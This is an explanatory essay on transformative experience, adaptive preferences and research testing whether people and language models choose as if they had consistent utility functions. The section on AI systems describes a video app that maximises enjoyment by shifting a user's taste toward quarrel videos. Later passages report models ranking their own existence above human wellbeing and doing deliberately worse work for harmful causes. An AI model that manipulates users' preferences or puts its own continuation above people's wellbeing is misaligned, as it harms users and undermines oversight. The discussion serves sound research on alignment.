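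### Values we can't yet imagine

So far we have assumed that people can predict how they will feel, but the philosopher L. A. Paul argues in *Transformative Experience* (2014) that they often can't. Some experiences, like tasting a durian for the first time, teach us something we couldn't have learned any other way. Some change what we care about. Having a child may do both. Someone without children can observe that parents value different things, but on Paul's view they can't know what it would be like to have those values, so they can't work out the utility of being a parent by imagining it.

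Pettigrew replies that we can treat this like any other uncertainty. Suppose that, judging by other parents, someone thinks being a parent has a 70% chance of having a utility of 10 for them and a 30% chance of having a utility of 2. The expected utility of parenthood is then 7.6. If staying childless has a utility of 6, they should have the child, even if they don't know in advance what either result feels like.

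Paul objects that relying on evidence about other people, instead of one's own sense of the life ahead, isn't an authentic way to make such a personal decision. She suggests that people should ask whether they want to discover who they would become. This matters, but it seems too permissive on its own, since people would also discover who they would become by joining a cult.

Other reasons for a choice don't depend on what the experience is like. A woman might adopt her orphaned nephew because he needs a home, even if she can't imagine what being his parent will be like. Paul's argument is strongest when the choice depends mainly on how life will feel, but even then, other people's experiences are some evidence of that.

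In *Aspiration* (2018), Agnes Callard questions the idea that people leap from one set of values to another. A student might take a music class because she wants to learn to love classical music. She can't be acting on a love she doesn't have yet, but she isn't there only for the grade either. She has a vague idea that something in the music is worth hearing. Callard says the student acts on a "proleptic" reason, which anticipates a value she only partly understands. The student expects to understand it better as she goes on, and to see that her first reasons were inadequate.

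Pettigrew's character Giang could be in this position. He values seriousness and thinks jokes are a waste of time, but would like to care a little less about seriousness and a little more about fun. He thinks spending time with his friend Gail, who has the balance right, would change him. If he already partly sees what Gail enjoys, he isn't choosing between two selves with settled values, and we don't need to weigh one against the other. Schmidtz's Kate, by contrast, started with a clear wish for a career and could have satisfied it in many ways.

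The cups machine can't aspire to value paperclips, because nothing about paperclips attracts it in December. Callard's account explains gradual changes that people welcome better than sudden ones they dread. It also leaves open how to tell good aspirations from bad ones, since a cult recruit may also feel that he has begun to see something important.

### How the change happened

*Autonomy for Changing Selves* (Pettigrew, 2021) notes that values can change because of outside forces, for reasons within a person, or without any particular cause. The same new preference may deserve more or less respect depending on where it came from. If the Russian nobleman now wants to keep his land, this could have happened in at least four ways.

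He might visit villages where landlords gave their land away and learn that moneylenders soon took it from the peasants. His wife would then have a good reason to revoke the document, because his younger self would probably have agreed if he had known this. She can make this argument without relying on a disputed theory of ideal reflection.

He might have planned the change, taking a job managing an estate because he thought he was too impractical and wanted to become more like the people who worked there. Korsgaard, in *Personal Identity and the Unity of Agency*, argues against Parfit that such a change need not produce a new self: "You are not a different person just because you are very different." She cares whether people bring about the change themselves. Someone who wants to be braver can use surgery or medicine instead of practice, as long as the choice is their own. But if outside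 forces alone changed them, they would lose the kind of continuity that matters.

He might have adapted to a lack of options, if the government forbade nobles to give away land and he gradually stopped wanting to. Jon Elster, in *Sour Grapes* (1983), compares such changes to the fable of the fox who can't reach some grapes and decides that they are sour. The fox doesn't choose this attitude, whereas a Stoic deliberately trains himself to want less. One test is to make the option available again. If the government lifts the ban and the nobleman wants to give his land away after all, he had only adapted. If he had changed his mind because he learned about the moneylenders, he wouldn't change it back. Contentment can therefore be misleading, since people with few opportunities may be satisfied because they have stopped wanting more.

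Finally, a neighbour who hopes to buy the estate might have manipulated the nobleman by lying to him about the peasants for years. The neighbour chose the new values for his own benefit, and the nobleman would probably reject them if he found out how he came to hold them, so his wife has good reason to keep her promise.

Real changes are often mixed, and Korsgaard admits that it is hard to say whether people who change drastically after a tragedy have changed themselves. Asking them whether they approve of the change doesn't settle the question. Pettigrew discusses this problem for "nudges", which steer people towards a choice without forcing them. A common test is whether people later judge that the nudge was good for them. But Paul and the legal scholar Cass Sunstein pointed out in 2019 that if a nudge changes people's values, they may approve of it only because of that change.

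### AI systems that change what people want

The same difficulty affects AI systems that try to satisfy their users. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (2024) argues that existing alignment methods wrongly assume that people's preferences stay the same, and so can reward a system for influencing its users in ways they may not want. The paper introduces the Dynamic Reward Markov Decision Process, a model in which a person's preferences can change and the AI can influence those preferences.

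Suppose a video app can show a user either cooking videos, which give her 5 points of enjoyment a day, or videos of people quarrelling, which give her 2. But after one day of watching quarrels, her taste would change, and they would give her 8 points a day from then on.

| Ten days of videos | Score by her taste on each day | Score by her original taste |
|---|---|---|
| Cooking | 50 | 50 |
| Quarrels | 2 + 9 × 8 = 74 | 20 |

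An app that maximises her enjoyment over ten days will show her quarrels. Changing her taste is the best way to get a high score, so the app will do it even without any intention to manipulate her. An app that considers only one day at a time will show her cooking, since 5 is more than 2. The paper finds that how far ahead a system plans can partly explain how much it influences people, and that adjusting this may reduce unwanted influence. But a short-sighted app could still change her taste by accident.

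If the app went by her original taste, it would show her cooking for ten days. But if we replace the quarrels with operas and keep the numbers the same, that rule would also never let her learn to love opera. We could require any change to be an improvement by both her original and her later taste, but learning to love opera would still fail by her original taste. The paper compares eight definitions of alignment that allow for changing preferences and finds that each either tends to cause undesirable influence or is too cautious. It suggests that there may be no straightforward solution.

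Quarrels and opera have identical scores, so no rule that uses only these scores can permit one and forbid the other. The app would need information about how her taste changed, such as whether she understood what was happening and could have stopped it. It could also ask her what she wants, but it would have to ask before it started to influence her, because a system that can change what people enjoy may also be able to change what they ask for. If she said, like Giang, that she wanted to broaden her tastes, the opera would be part of her own plan.

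## Do people and language models behave as if they had a utility function?

The video app had a number for how much its user enjoyed each day's videos. Psychologists and economists usually have only people's choices, and must infer what people want from those. This is difficult because someone who faces the same choice twice may choose differently the second time.

### Tversky's gambles

The best-known evidence that people's preferences go in circles comes from an experiment the psychologist Amos Tversky published in 1969, in which eight students chose between five gambles. Song, Jennings and Davis-Stober (2025) later gave the same gambles to language models in *Benchmarking the Rationality of AI Decision Making Using the Transitivity Axiom*.

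| Gamble | Chance of winning | Prize | Average payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 7/24 | $5.00 | $1.46 |
| B | 8/24 | $4.75 | $1.58 |
| C | 9/24 | $4.50 | $1.69 |
| D | 10/24 | $4.25 | $1.77 |
| E | 11/24 | $4.00 | $1.83 |

Someone comparing neighbouring gambles might ignore the small difference in chance and take the larger prize, choosing A over B, B over C, C over D, and D over E. But E offers a much better chance of winning than A, so the same person might choose E over A, which makes their preferences circular.

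Each student faced every pair of gambles 20 times, with other choices in between so they wouldn't just repeat an answer they remembered. Tversky counted a student as preferring one gamble to another if they chose it more than half the time. By this count, some of the students had circular preferences.

Regenwetter, Dana and Davis-Stober object to this way of counting in *Transitivity of Preferences* (2011). In their example, a student called Jim meets his adviser three times a week, and each time he offers her a choice of two places. She always picks whichever is closer to where she is teaching that day. As a result, she chooses the alumni centre over the library two thirds of the time, the library over the coffee shop two thirds of the time, and the coffee shop over the alumni centre two thirds of the time. Jim sees only this pattern and begins to doubt that she is rational.

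| Day | Closest | Second | Furthest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monday | Alumni centre | Library | Coffee shop |
| Wednesday | Library | Coffee shop | Alumni centre |
| Friday | Coffee shop | Alumni centre | Library |

Her ranking is transitive on each day. The circle appears only when Jim adds up her choices across days, just as a company board's votes can form a circle even when each director has a consistent ranking.

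Regenwetter and colleagues therefore use a different test. They suppose that a person has a transitive ranking on each occasion, but not always the same one. If P(x, y) is how often the person chooses x over y, then for any three options

P(x, y) + P(y, z) − P(x, z) ≤ 1.

To see why, suppose someone ranks x above y on 90% of occasions and y above z on 90%. Both rankings must hold together on at least 80% of occasions, and x ranks above z on all of those. Jim's adviser just passes the test, because ⅔ + ⅔ − ⅓ = 1. Another adviser chooses the alumni centre over the library 90% of the time, the library over the coffee shop 90% of the time, and the alumni centre over the coffee shop only 70% of the time. He fails because 0.9 + 0.9 − 0.7 = 1.1, which is more than 1, even though his majority choices are not circular.

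When Regenwetter and colleagues applied this test to 107 sets of choices from earlier experiments, only 12 broke the limits, and only four of those did so by a statistically significant amount. At the usual 5% threshold, about five would do so by chance. In 1985, Geoffrey Iverson and Jean-Claude Falmagne reanalysed Tversky's own data with the correct statistics and found that only one of his violations was significant. *Intransitivity and transitivity of preferences*, by Ranyard and Taylor, reviews six repetitions of the experiment. The early ones supported Tversky, but the later ones cast doubt on his result. *Risky decision making* likewise reports that recent attempts did not reproduce the circular pattern.

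This doesn't prove that people's preferences are transitive. Someone who preferred A to B, B to C and C to A half the time, and the reverse the other half, would choose each option in a pair 50% of the time and pass the test without ever having a transitive ranking.

An agent can also have a transitive ranking on each occasion without having a single utility function across all of them. Jim's adviser has a single utility function if we describe the outcomes by how far she has to walk. But we don't know what changed for Tversky's students between trials. If nothing they cared about changed, no single utility function fits all their choices, though a separate one might fit each choice.

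### When people break rules they accept

People may violate an axiom because they disagree with it or because they don't notice they are violating it. Nielsen and Rehbeck (2022), in *When Choices Are Mistakes*, tried to find out which. They showed 110 people, mostly undergraduates, six rules for choosing between lotteries with prizes of up to $30. The subjects could let a rule choose for them or choose for themselves, and the choice could determine what they were paid. The subjects then chose between lotteries that Nielsen and Rehbeck had picked because they often lead people to break the rules.

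| Rule | Wanted the rule | Of these, broke it |
|---|---|---|
| Dominance: choose p over q if p gives the better chance of winning more than any given amount | 90% | 85% |
| Consistency: if you choose p over q once, always do | 85% | 46% |
| Transitivity: if you choose p over q and q over r, choose p over r | 83% | 43% |
| Irrelevant alternatives: if you choose p from p, q and r, choose p from p and q | 83% | 38% |
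| Independence: if you choose p over q, still do so when each is mixed with r | 83% | 75% |
| Branch independence: if p and q are each mixed with r, replacing r with s should not change your choice | 82% | 24% |

Nielsen and Rehbeck also offered subjects the opposite of each rule, such as "if you choose p over q and q over r, choose r over p". Only about 11% of subjects wanted these, so they weren't just agreeing with anything they were shown. But wanting a rule didn't help people follow it. Subjects who had chosen a rule broke it 30% of the time, compared with 24% for those who hadn't chosen it, a difference that could be due to chance.

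Finally, subjects saw each conflict between a rule they wanted and the lotteries they had chosen. They could change either, both or neither. In 47% of cases they changed their lottery choices to fit the rule, in 13% they gave up the rule, and in 37% they left the conflict as it was.

So when people resolved a conflict, they usually sided with the axiom. This supports the view that many violations are mistakes by people's own standards. It is weaker evidence that the axioms are right, because subjects first saw the rules as patterns of coloured circles, and a rule can look more attractive in the abstract than in a hard case. In a shorter online experiment about Independence, people with lower scores on a test of reflective thinking were more likely to change their choices to follow the axiom, which doesn't suggest that only careful thinkers come to accept it.

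The 37% are hard to interpret because they may not have cared enough to change anything, or may have thought the rule was right in general but wrong in this case. *Axiom Preferences and Choice Mistakes under Risk* (2026) notes that if people regard their violations as rational and stick to them, expected utility theory may not be an adequate standard. The experiment also doesn't test Completeness, because subjects couldn't say that they were indifferent or had no preference.

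### Which preferences would they have if they were consistent?

A person who wants to remove an inconsistency has to decide which choice to change. Someone who makes Allais's choices could become consistent by taking the safer gamble both times or the riskier one both times. Many economists who advise on policy try to work out which consistent preferences such a person really has, then use those preferences to measure what is good for the person. Their critics call this preference purification.

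Thoma (2026) argues in *The precision fallacy* that such preferences may not exist. One of her examples is a person choosing between three flats.

| Flat | Size | Commute | Nature |
|---|---|---|---|
| C | Small | Medium | Close |
| D | Medium | Short | Far away |
| E | Large | Long | Medium distance |

If she prefers whichever flat has more advantages, she will prefer D to C because D is larger and has a shorter commute. She will prefer E to D because E is larger and closer to nature, and C to E because C has a shorter commute and is closer to nature.

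Thoma accepts, for the sake of argument, that rationality requires her to replace her circular preferences with a consistent ranking. But many rankings are consistent, and she may never have decided how many extra minutes on the train a larger living room is worth. Thoma calls it a fallacy to infer, from the fact that she ought to have precise preferences, that we can measure her welfare precisely now.

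She describes three ways in which people's attitudes can be too vague to settle a ranking. They may not know how to weigh one desire against another, as with the flats. They may have no settled attitude to risk, so that nothing about them determines which of Allais's choices they should change. Or a desire may be vague. Someone might want a flat with tasteful fixtures, but replacing one ornate door handle never seems to turn a tacky flat into a tasteful one. They could therefore be indifferent between each flat and the next in a long series of such replacements, but prefer the last to the first.

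This matters when governments or companies steer people's choices "for their own good". A shopper might buy whatever is at eye level by the till, whether that is sugary snacks or fruit. An economist might conclude that the shopper really prefers the fruit, but that conclusion could just reflect the economist's own view of what people should eat. Thoma suggests either using methods that leave some options unranked, such as one by Douglas Bernheim and Antonio Rangel, or admitting that the ranking includes values other than the person's own.

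Her argument applies less well to some of Nielsen and Rehbeck's violations. If someone picks a lottery that is worse in every respect than another, the only sensible correction is to switch to the better one, and we can be fairly confident that they would want to. But someone torn between flats, or between a safe gamble and a risky one, doesn't already have a precise utility function and would have to create one.

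### Fitting utilities to a language model's choices

Researchers have recently put similar questions to language models, the AI systems behind chatbots. Models don't get tired, so researchers can ask one thousands of questions, and they can ask each question without showing the model its earlier answers. But a model's answers also vary, so researchers need a way to fit utilities to choices that aren't perfectly consistent.

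One method goes back to the psychologist Louis Thurstone. It supposes that the utility of each outcome x fluctuates around an average μ(x) with variance σ²(x), and that the chooser picks whichever outcome has the higher utility at that moment. The probability of choosing x over y is then

P(x ≻ y) = Φ( (μ(x) − μ(y)) / √(σ²(x) + σ²(y)) ),

where Φ(d) is the probability that a standard bell-curve variable is below d. Suppose x, y and z have averages of 2, 1 and 0, and each has a variance of ½. The chooser will then pick x over y 84% of the time, y over z 84% of the time, and x over z 98% of the time. A computer program searches for the averages and variances that best match the observed choices. If the choices often go in circles, no numbers will match them well.

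In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) used this method on 18 open and 5 proprietary models. They wrote 500 short descriptions of possible states of the world, such as "You receive a pet parrot" and "AIs gain the legal right to own property". They showed a model two of these at a time and asked which it would prefer, allowing only "A" or "B" as an answer. They asked each question with the options in both orders and combined the answers.

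Larger models gave more decisive answers, and a utility function fitted their answers better. Mazeika and colleagues also took three outcomes at a time and checked whether a model's preferences between them formed a circle. If a model answered at random, this would happen a quarter of the time, because two of the eight possible patterns are circles. In the largest models it happened less than 1% of the time. They conclude that language models have value systems "in a meaningful sense", and that some of these are alarming, since some models put their own existence above human wellbeing.

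The researchers also tested the fitted utilities on choices they had held back. This test matters because we can always invent a utility function for behaviour we have already seen, as for the twitching robot. We learn something about the model when a single ranking predicts answers that weren't used to fit it.

Because the models had to choose, however, a 50% result can mean several things. A model could be indifferent between two outcomes or have a preferential gap between them, and we would need to improve one outcome slightly to tell these apart. The model could also always answer "A", which would give every outcome 50% once the researchers had combined the two orders.

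The gaps between utilities on Thurstone's scale also differ in meaning from those in von Neumann and Morgenstern's theory, because they come from how reliably an agent picks one outcome over another rather than from its willingness to gamble. Someone who always takes $2 rather than $1 would have a large gap between the two amounts on Thurstone's scale, even if the extra dollar hardly matters to them.

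### What averaging can hide

Combining a model's answers can also create a preference order that wasn't there. Suppose a model answers questions about x, y and z in two different contexts.

| | x over y | y over z | x over z |
|---|---|---|---|
| First context | 90% | 90% | 40% |
| Second context | 40% | 40% | 80% |
| Average | 65% | 65% | 60% |

In the first context, its majority choices form a cycle: x over y, y over z, and z over x. In the second, the cycle is reversed. But the averages across the two contexts rank x above y and y above z, and they pass Regenwetter and colleagues' test. Averaging can therefore make cyclic choices look like a consistent ranking, which is the reverse of what happened when Jim combined consistent rankings and got a cycle.

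Wasson, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Do large language models rank moral values?*, found something like this in real models. They tested GPT-5.2 and versions of Llama 4, Gemini, DeepSeek and Grok, without letting them reason before answering. The models read pairs of short stories in which someone violates a moral principle, such as fairness or loyalty, and had to say which violation was worse. The stories covered seven principles and came in six groups, ordered by the severity of the violations. Each group appeared in two orders, which made 12 sets of choices for each model and 60 in all.

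The researchers read off the probability a model gave each answer, so they didn't need to ask the same question repeatedly. They applied three tests to each set.

| Test | Sets that passed |
|---|---|
| The majority choices fit a single ranking | 36 of 60 |
| At least 90% of choices for each pair fit a single ranking | 8 of 60 |
| The choices fit a mixture of transitive rankings | 13 of 60 |

Reversing the order of the two stories changed the ranking, or the pattern of violations, in 26 of the 30 groups. In one of Grok's groups, causing physical harm went from worst to second least bad. Averaging each model's answers over all 12 sets, however, produced a clear ranking for four of the five models, and these rankings were nearly the same. They put physical harm first and disloyalty at or near the bottom, much as people do. For GPT-5.2, DeepSeek and Grok, the average ranking did not match any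 of the model's individual sets.

Mazeika and colleagues also averaged over both orders of the options. This is reasonable if the aim is to remove a model's tendency to favour the first option, but the result describes a pattern across many questions and may not predict how the model will answer any one of them. Moral stories may also be harder than most of the 500 outcomes, because each story involves many details besides the principle it violates. Since Wasson and colleagues took the models' first answers, their results may not apply to models that reason before answering.

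### Making an option better

If a model's preferences reflect what it values, they should respond sensibly when we change the options. *Incoherent Values?* (Ajayi, Chowdhury and Lazar, 2026) tested this with 100 statements, most of the kind that Mazeika and colleagues had used. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote three worse and three better versions of each statement, forming a seven-step ladder. One ladder might run from a treatment that slightly eases a disease to one that cures it. People revised the faulty ladders, and the researchers kept only those that another model, GPT-5.5, put in the intended order.

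They then compared every step with 30 other statements, asking each question 20 times, ten in each order. As a statement improves, a model should choose it at least as often. If it chooses A over B, and a better version of A over A, but chooses B over the better version, its preferences go in a circle. They counted how many of the 3,000 series of seven comparisons contained no reversal. The results for OpenAI's GPT-5.4 models follow.

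| Model | Without reasoning | With reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 Nano | 25.3% | 58.2% |
| GPT-5.4 Mini | 54.1% | 74.3% |
| GPT-5.4 | 41.3% | 58.6% |

Letting a model reason made it more consistent every time, but the smaller Mini was more consistent than the full-sized model in both columns. This conflicts with Mazeika and colleagues' finding that consistency grows with scale, although the two studies measure different things. A model can rank a fixed list without circular preferences and still respond erratically when someone rewrites an item on it.

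The test is strict, as Ajayi and colleagues acknowledge. A single dip at any of the seven steps counts as a failure, even if the model chooses the statement much more often at the top of the ladder than at the bottom. Chance could cause some of these dips. If a model's probability of choosing a statement rose from 50% to 55%, and its 20 answers were independent, it would choose the better version less often almost a third of the time. But the researchers set the models to give their most likely answer each time, so chance probably causes fewer dips than this calculation suggests.

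In another way, the test is too easy. A model that always answered "A" would choose every step exactly half the time and never show a reversal. The percentages are therefore more useful for comparing a model with and without reasoning than for measuring how coherent its values are.

### Models and gambles

Some evidence on choices between gambles is more favourable. Song and colleagues gave Tversky's gambles and others like them to ten Llama 2 and Llama 3 models, in 60,000 trials. They found only 11 clear violations of transitivity, all in versions trained to hold conversations or follow instructions. But they too combined answers to the same question in different orders, which may have hidden some inconsistency.

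In *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models*, Buchanan and Foster (2026) had twelve models choose between investments with different average returns and risks. The models' rankings were almost perfectly transitive, and they rejected investments that were clearly worse. All twelve were averse to risk, though some much more than others. But the strength of a model's preference between two investments could change if the researchers moved one of them in the list or added a third that was worse than both. These changes affected which investment the model chose only if the two were already close.

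The models in this experiment had to answer immediately. In *Sparks of Rationality*, Tak, Banayeeanzade and colleagues (2026) tested models on the axioms of Completeness, Transitivity, Continuity and Independence, and found that they satisfied them more often when they could reason first. With reasoning, the small model Qwen3-4B almost always took a gamble if its average payoff was higher than the sure amount on offer, and almost always declined it otherwise.

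But Qwen's attitude to risk changed with its prompt. When the researchers prompted it to be afraid, it almost never gambled, and when they prompted it to be angry, it took some gambles with a lower average payoff than the sure amount. Its choices satisfied the axioms only slightly less often than before. Like Jim's adviser, it could be fairly consistent on each occasion without having a single ranking for all of them. Buchanan and Foster also found that they could train an open model to have whatever attitude to risk they chose, so a good fit doesn't show that a preference would survive further training.

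### Estimating what someone else wants

An AI assistant that books a flight has to estimate what its user wants, whatever its own preferences are. Ford, Bahk and colleagues (2026) tested six models on this task in *LLM-Derived Preference Judgments Are Not Self-Consistent*. They gave each model a description of what a person wanted and asked it to estimate, in dollars, how much flights, flats and hotel rooms were worth to that person.

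The researchers asked models about the same preference in two ways. For example, a model might estimate that a traveller would pay up to $400 for a direct flight and $300 for a flight with a stop. It should then also say that the traveller would be indifferent between the two if the direct flight cost $100 more. If it says $160 instead, no single set of dollar values fits all its answers.

Ford and colleagues found large disagreements, especially between the two kinds of question, even after averaging many answers. Their test assumes that paying a dollar more always makes an offer exactly a dollar worse, which may not be true of someone on a tight budget, so small disagreements wouldn't mean much. Large ones are a problem for an assistant that fits a utility function to such estimates and then acts on it. But these are a model's estimates of someone else's preferences, so the disagreements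 don't show whether the model's own choices are consistent.

### Do preferred outcomes make a model work harder?

A person who wants something will usually make an effort to get it. In *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, Zhou and Ackerman (2026) tested whether the same is true of seven language models: DeepSeek V3.2, GPT-5.4 mini, GLM-5.1, Kimi K2.5, MiMo V2.5 Pro, Qwen3.5 9B and Qwen3.6 Plus. They first fitted utilities to each model's choices about government policies and about saving the lives of people of various religions, people of various nationalities, and animals of various species. The utilities predicted 94.4% of the choices not used in the fitting, and at least 88.9% for every model in each of the four areas.

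The models then wrote essays, grant proposal summaries and reports on technical failures, and translated Chinese texts into English. Each task was part of a competition, and according to the prompt, a sponsor would fund a particular outcome if the model's work won. For each comparison, a model did the same task twice, once for an outcome in the top third of its ranking and once for one in the bottom third. Three other models judged which piece was better without knowing what the sponsor had promised.

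The work for the preferred outcome won 51.2% of the time (95% confidence interval 48.7% to 53.6%), compared with the 50% expected if the promised outcomes made no difference. None of the 28 combinations of model and task showed a clear effect.

The models could have done better work, and the judges could have noticed. Zhou and Ackerman checked this by making three other changes to the prompt.

| Comparison | How often the first won |
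|---|---|
| Preferred outcome against dispreferred outcome | 51.2% |
| Added plea to do well against no plea | 76.8% |
| "World-class" writer against "skilled" writer | 61.2% |
| Harmful cause against no cause | 40.5% |

The last row shows that the models did worse work when winning would pay for something harmful, so they didn't simply ignore what the sponsor would fund. However, developers had probably trained the models not to support these causes, so the worse work may be a mild form of refusal.

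The utilities that predicted the models' answers so well did not predict how well the models would work. The models may still have had such preferences and kept them out of their work, as a good worker might. A translator might hope that a charity will save people in her own country first, but translate just as carefully when the money will go elsewhere. This explanation seems less plausible for the policies, since people often work harder for political causes they believe in.

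So a close fit is good evidence about how a model will answer more questions of the same kind. To say that the model has goals, we would need evidence that the same ranking guides what it does when nobody is asking it to choose between two sentences. Since these studies, developers have released models that work on their own for long periods. How those models choose to spend that time might be a better test than the quality of the essays they write for an imaginary sponsor.
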